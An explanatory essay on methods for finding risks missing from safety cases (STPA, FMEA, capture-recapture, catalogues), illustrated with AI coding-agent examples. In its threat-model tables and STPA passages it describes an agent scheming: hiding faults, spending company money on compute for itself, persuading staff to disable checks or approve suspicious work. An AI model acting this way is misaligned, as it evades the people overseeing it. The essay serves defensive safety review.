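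The scores do not provide a hit rate or a false alarm rate. A hit rate would require a list of known flaws to check the model's findings against. To get a false alarm rate, someone would have to investigate whether each defeater was right, because a doubt can be specific and reasonable but still wrong, or generic but still lead to a real flaw.

Rohlinger and his co-authors also trained software to score defeaters. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed cases and false positives, was 0.84 out of 1. They trained it on scores on which the two experts had agreed. It can therefore reproduce the experts' judgment of how a defeater reads, but it can't determine whether a robot would stop in the middle of a road.

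*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes using language models for this purpose as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgment. Models have improved much since Viger and colleagues' experiment, so newer ones may well produce better defeaters. The experiment suggested earlier for human reviewers, in which known hazards are removed from finished safety cases, could also measure how many of those hazards a current model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

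Companies may also use models to write the safety case itself. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can seem coherent without anyone understanding them. If the same model writes the argument and the defeaters, it may miss the same risk both times.

### A doubt that fits every list

A reviewer can object to any list of hazards by writing "unless there are others". Goodenough and his co-authors include this defeater in the keypad argument as "Unless not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". The objection is legitimate, but because a reviewer can raise it without knowing anything about keypads, it doesn't identify which error is missing from the list.

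Checking for interactions is more productive, because the reviewer can combine the listed hazards and controls. The reviewer identified the risk of the robot being stranded in traffic by combining two items already in the safety case. No combination of collision, traffic and fire would reveal the risk of someone tripping over the robot when it is parked across a pavement at night.

Bloomfield and his co-authors leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document and compare that search with hazard analysis. Mallory Graydon of NASA is more sceptical. Rohlinger and his co-authors report that her work suggests a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis, partly because some researchers now use "defeater" for hazards and failures as well as for flaws in reasoning. To learn that people might trip over the robot, the reviewer would have to study how it parks and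 who uses the pavement after dark.

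## Searching for risks without the developer's list

As the fault tree experiments suggest, a reviewer who has read a developer's list of risks will probably find it harder to think of others. Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by writing their own list first.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this order for mapping risk pathways, judging how serious a failure could be and weighing the evidence. It also recommends that each reviewer work alone before the group meets, because colleagues can influence a reviewer as much as the developer can. The reviewers only partly followed this advice. They read DeepMind's safety case before brainstorming risk pathways, so they already knew it was about stealth and situational awareness.

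Reviewers' own list of risks also helps them decide how much evidence to ask for. If they can think of several plausible ways a system could cause severe harm, they should want more confidence in the top-level claim than if they can think of none.

Reviewers still need to know what the system is, who uses it and what it can reach. The developer can tell them this while holding back the list of risks, although the description may have gaps too. Once the reviewers have saved a dated copy of their own list, they can compare it with the developer's. A risk that only the reviewers listed may be an omission, so they have to check whether the top-level claim covers it.

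### Arguing for the same system in a second way

One way to search for missing risks is to argue for the system's safety again with a different structure. Barrett and colleagues did something similar for RobotCorp, the imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people.

RobotCorp began with DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming. That argument did not suit a customer because it relied on oversight inside Google, which customers do not get when they buy the model. DeepMind's external reviewers had also assumed that "severe" meant losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty.

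The team therefore added a division by risk pathway. Their target was to keep the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm in three months below 1 in 10,000. They allowed half of this for harm involving human malice and a quarter each, or 1 in 40,000, for the agent's mistakes and its scheming. They then divided scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's other systems.

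When the team asked how bad code could injure someone, they thought of physical limits on the robot that no software can override. When they asked about other systems, they thought of the finance department, the company's contracts and the safety evidence itself, since an agent that writes tests produces evidence about its own code. People writing an argument about whether a model is stealthy have little reason to think about any of these.

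The new argument is still a draft, and most of its evidence does not exist yet. The team left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases they did not write. The branch for the robots' code also uses the whole 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for the other systems, though the team say they had not yet set those shares. They plan to remove the inherited inability argument from any future version. They also changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to keep paying for the controls and evidence it would need.

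The following table is an illustration, not a result. It lists eight ways such an agent could cause harm and marks which argument structures would give an author a clear reason to consider each one. The hazard-based argument starts from injuries the robot could cause, the process-based argument follows a software standard, and the property-based argument claims that a named version of the agent cannot secretly sabotage the company.

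| Failure scenario | Hazard | Process | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hides a fault that makes the arm move too fast | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent misreads a requirement and sets the speed too high | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sensor fails while a worker is within reach | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers approve the agent's changes without reading them | No | Yes | No |
| A new model replaces the one that the company tested | No | Yes | Yes |
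| Extra tools give the agent abilities that the tests missed | No | No | Yes |
| The agent spends company money on computing for itself | No | No | Yes |
| The agent persuades an employee to switch off a check | No | No | No |

The hazard-based argument covers three of the eight scenarios. Adding the process-based argument raises the total to five, and adding the property-based argument instead raises it to six. All three together cover seven, so the eighth scenario would have to be found another way. Different scenarios would give different totals, but a second structure will usually add most when it starts from a different kind of question.

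In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York proposed widening the scope of the whole argument. They call for safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case considers a system's technical and social sides together, and a grounded case builds on established safety engineering. For RobotCorp, this approach would raise questions missing from the table, such as whether the robot's cameras record the workers around it.

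Feakins and colleagues, also at York, want AI developers to identify and assess hazards throughout a system's life and to base the safety argument on that work. They object to writing a separate safety case for one stage, such as the first phase of a model's training, because decisions made at one stage affect the others. A wider scope would catch some risks that arise from interactions between stages, but it would also need more evidence. The proposal alone cannot show how many risks developers would find by following it.

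### STPA and unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from who controls what. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, and has four steps:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. For RobotCorp, a loss might be an injured worker, and a hazard might be an arm that moves while someone is within reach.
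2. They draw a diagram of the controllers, which may be people, teams or programs. It shows the commands each controller gives, called control actions, and the feedback each one receives.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
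4. They work out why a controller might do this. The feedback might be late, for example, or the controller might have a mistaken picture of the situation.

Suppose a safety engineer at RobotCorp can suspend the coding agent. The engineer might fail to suspend it while it is writing dangerous code, or might suspend it halfway through an urgent repair. The engineer might also act after the code has reached the robots, or lift the suspension before anyone has found the cause. None of these requires a broken part, so a search for component failures could miss all four.

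*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. The loss under analysis was a leak of the company's intellectual property. The analysis covered at least 24 control actions, which means at least 96 questions in the third step.

Mylius worked out the causes of four unsafe control actions. In one, staff detect a leak but delay shutting the agent down because the research is commercially urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. That requires both a technical weakness (the agent has a way to send the auditor persuasive material) and a human one (the auditor can be persuaded).

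These findings are useful, but they concern the causes of only one hazard, from a set of 18 that Mylius took from an existing threat model. If the threat model had left out a hazard, the four questions might not have revealed it. Mylius also compared the results with a published sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

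Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, using public documents. Each method found a different kind of problem:

- *STECA*, which looks for missing duties in a plan, turned up about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit but nobody who could reduce it.
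- *STPA* showed how a correct decision to stop the agent could come too late, because a warning waited in a queue or the approval took too long.
- *FRAM*, which examines how everyday variations combine, showed how checks could weaken although nothing had failed. A human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, for instance, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code.

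Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a company, so they could not tell whether any of this happens in practice. They also warn that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly produce a different set of hazards.

### STPA against failure mode analysis

The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts go through a system part by part, or a procedure step by step, and ask how each could fail and with what effect. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. They trained 21 students in all three methods and divided them into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each, and listed the safety requirements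 for the software.

| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The researchers call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that a search finds. Here it means each method's share of the three methods' combined output, so a requirement that every group missed does not count against any method. The three figures add up to exactly 100 per cent. The sum would be higher if two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. Either the methods never found the same requirement, or the researchers counted duplicates separately, which seems more likely because all three groups studied the same train door.

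In the experiment, STPA produced more varied lists than FMEA. On average, its lists were also about 36 per cent longer and took about 23 per cent more time. The STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time. But each method produced only three group reports, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. Nobody checked whether a longer list would have prevented more accidents.

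Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison in which Leveson and colleagues analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes with both STPA and the methods in ARP 4761. Leveson's team reported that STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 methods missed, especially ones involving software, people and operations. A test by people with no stake in STPA would be stronger evidence.

Hospitals have used both methods on radiotherapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found 62 suitable studies. About 75 per cent used FMEA and 10 per cent used STPA. Only one, by Pawlicki and colleagues (2016), used both on the same treatment. In that study, FMEA identified 132 failure modes, while STPA identified 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them.

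A causal scenario is a smaller unit than a failure mode, so STPA did not necessarily find more than three times as much. In another study in the review, FMEA produced 57 failure modes with 165 causes, so counting causes instead of failure modes would have almost tripled its total.

The counts also depend on who does the analysis. FMEA studies of stereotactic radiosurgery listed from 99 to 409 failure modes. Two studies applied STPA to the same model of treatment machine. One reported 144 unsafe control actions and 385 causal scenarios, and the other reported 110 and 254. The studies may have differed in scope or level of detail, but a reviewer cannot assume that competent STPAs will produce the same list.

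### Estimating how many risks are still missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of risks. If n1 and n2 are the numbers of risks that two reviewers find and m is the number that both find, the estimated total is:

N = (n1 × n2) / m

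Suppose one reviewer finds 12 risks, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's risks. If the second reviewer also found half of all the risks, there are 20 in total. Together, the two reviewers found 16, which leaves about 4 that neither found.

Now suppose that both reviewers had read the developer's list first, and that this raised the overlap from 6 to 9. Together they would have found 13 risks, three fewer than before, and the estimated total would fall to about 13. They would appear to have missed almost none, even though they would have missed seven if there really are 20. Reviewers who use this method therefore have to write their own lists before seeing the developer's.

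Reviewers can think too much alike even if they don't share a list. Two of the four people who wrote *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* had also worked on the external review of DeepMind's safety case. Both groups warned that human oversight of AI can weaken over time. The warning may well be right, but the groups agree partly because they share two members. Reviewers who ask the same language model for ideas could have the same problem.

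Even with fully independent reviewers, the formula will underestimate the total if some risks are much harder to find than others. Suppose two reviewers each have a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 10 obvious risks, and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 10 obscure ones. On average, each reviewer finds 10 risks, and about 8.2 of them are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 12 instead of 20, because both lists consist mostly of the obvious risks and overlap so much that they look nearly complete.

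Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues tested the main versions of the method on data from real inspections with known numbers of defects. With too few inspectors, none of the versions was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. Briand's team recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

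The two teams that studied the London warfarin service found 61 and 72 risks, with at most 30 on both lists. If the overlap was 30, the teams found 103 different risks between them, and the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of about 146. A smaller overlap would mean a higher total and a larger share missed. This suggests that two competent teams together missed at least 30 per cent of the risks. The estimate is rough because the teams used different methods, which could have reduced the overlap, but shared facilitators, which could have increased it.

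The result also depends on how people match the entries. One reviewer might write "the arm moves too fast" and another "the speed limit fails". Counting these as one risk raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total. With lists of 12 and 10 risks, an overlap of 6 gives an estimate of 20, an overlap of 5 gives 24, and an overlap of 7 gives about 17. A large gap between the estimate and the number of risks found is a good reason to keep searching, but a small gap is weak evidence that the list is complete.

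### Incident records and risk catalogues

Incident records can reveal risks that nobody on a review team would have imagined. For each incident, a reviewer can ask whether something similar could happen to this system and, if so, which branch of the argument covers it. DeepMind's external reviewers used the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures in a similar way.

An incident record exists only if something went wrong and somebody noticed and reported it. Suppose a type of failure happens twice a year across an industry and companies report one case in ten. Over three years, the expected number of reports is 0.6, so there is about a 55 per cent chance that a database contains none. Anthropic found some of its 2026 test-environment incidents only when it searched its own past records, so no outside database could have included them before then. New systems have the shortest records and may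 fail in ways that older ones could not.

A catalogue collects risks that people have thought of, whether or not they have happened. The *AI Risk Repository*, which researchers led by Peter Slattery at MIT released in 2024, gathered more than 700 risks from 43 earlier lists. Catalogue entries tend to be general. For example, "overreliance on AI" applies to almost any system, so a reviewer has to turn it into a specific question, such as whether RobotCorp's engineers could still find a fault in the code without the agent's help.

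Hindmarsh and colleagues compiled a more specific catalogue for radiotherapy. It contains 579 high-risk failure modes from published studies, about 317 of them distinct. The most common, problems with the dose prescription, appears 25 times. A clinic that had never considered one of these failure modes would have good reason to look into it.

However, the catalogue has no entries for immobilizing and positioning the patient. The step could still be risky, because Hindmarsh and colleagues included only the failure modes that each study had rated as high-risk, and some studies published only part of their lists. The ratings also depend on local procedures, and they warn clinics not to use another clinic's scores. A reviewer who treated the catalogue as complete would repeat the other teams' omissions.

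Looking at guidance from another field can be more productive. Barrett and colleagues compared RobotCorp's argument with advice on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, because a scheming AI is somewhat like a disloyal employee. They found that RobotCorp had not considered whether the agent might manipulate employees, teach a disloyal employee new skills or give an outsider access to the company's systems. They also found that the argument contained little about stolen commercial secrets.

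RobotCorp had left misuse by people to another safety case, which could explain why it missed some of these risks. Barrett and colleagues say that in a real project, such omissions might mean the company had chosen the wrong pathways to study. The comparison is also limited because someone using guidance about employees would have no reason to ask what happens when thousands of copies of the same agent make the same mistake.

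### What the searches cost

The published figures are hard to compare, because they come from different systems and count different things:

| Method | Known cost | Known yield |
|---|---|---|
| Second structure | RobotCorp: four people and two advisers over 12 weeks, including other work | Several new branches, but no count of risks |
| STPA | Students: about 2 hours per group. Google: two engineers, part-time for five months | Students: lists 36 per cent longer than with FMEA. Google: defects linked to at least four major incidents |
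| Capture-recapture | Two independent searches, plus the time to match their results | No new risks, only an estimate of how many are missing |
| Incidents and catalogues | No separate figure | RobotCorp: at least three kinds of risk missing from its argument |

Google's figures come from a trial on the reliability of its services. Mylius cites the trial as evidence that STPA need not be expensive. The engineers found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about them earlier. The incidents had already happened, so hindsight may have made their connection to the defects look clearer than it would have been at the time.

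STPA can also take time from people who have other work. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes an analysis at a large public hospital by four medical physicists who knew about hazard analysis. They worked with a clinical team, mainly two more physicists and two radiation therapists, who brought in doctors and other staff when necessary.

Language models could reduce the work these searches take. Mylius argues that STPA's small, well-defined steps are easier to delegate to a model than an open-ended request for hazards. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest possible causes for each unsafe control action and another to group those causes. They warn that this can skew which causes people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

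A reviewer with only a few days should start with separate lists of risks, written before reading the developer's list, because a list written afterwards would not be independent. Comparing those lists with incident records and with guidance from a related field needs little extra preparation. STPA suits a longer review better, particularly if safety depends on people and software giving each other the right instructions in time. A second structure makes most sense when the developer's argument rests on a single property, as DeepMind's did.

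Searching for risks is only part of the work, because somebody then has to deal with the ones found. Of the radiotherapy studies, 62 per cent recommended new or changed procedures, 54 per cent recommended more checks and 44 per cent recommended training. Very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of the error. Most of the recommendations would give staff more work, and overworked staff may carry out the existing checks less carefully.
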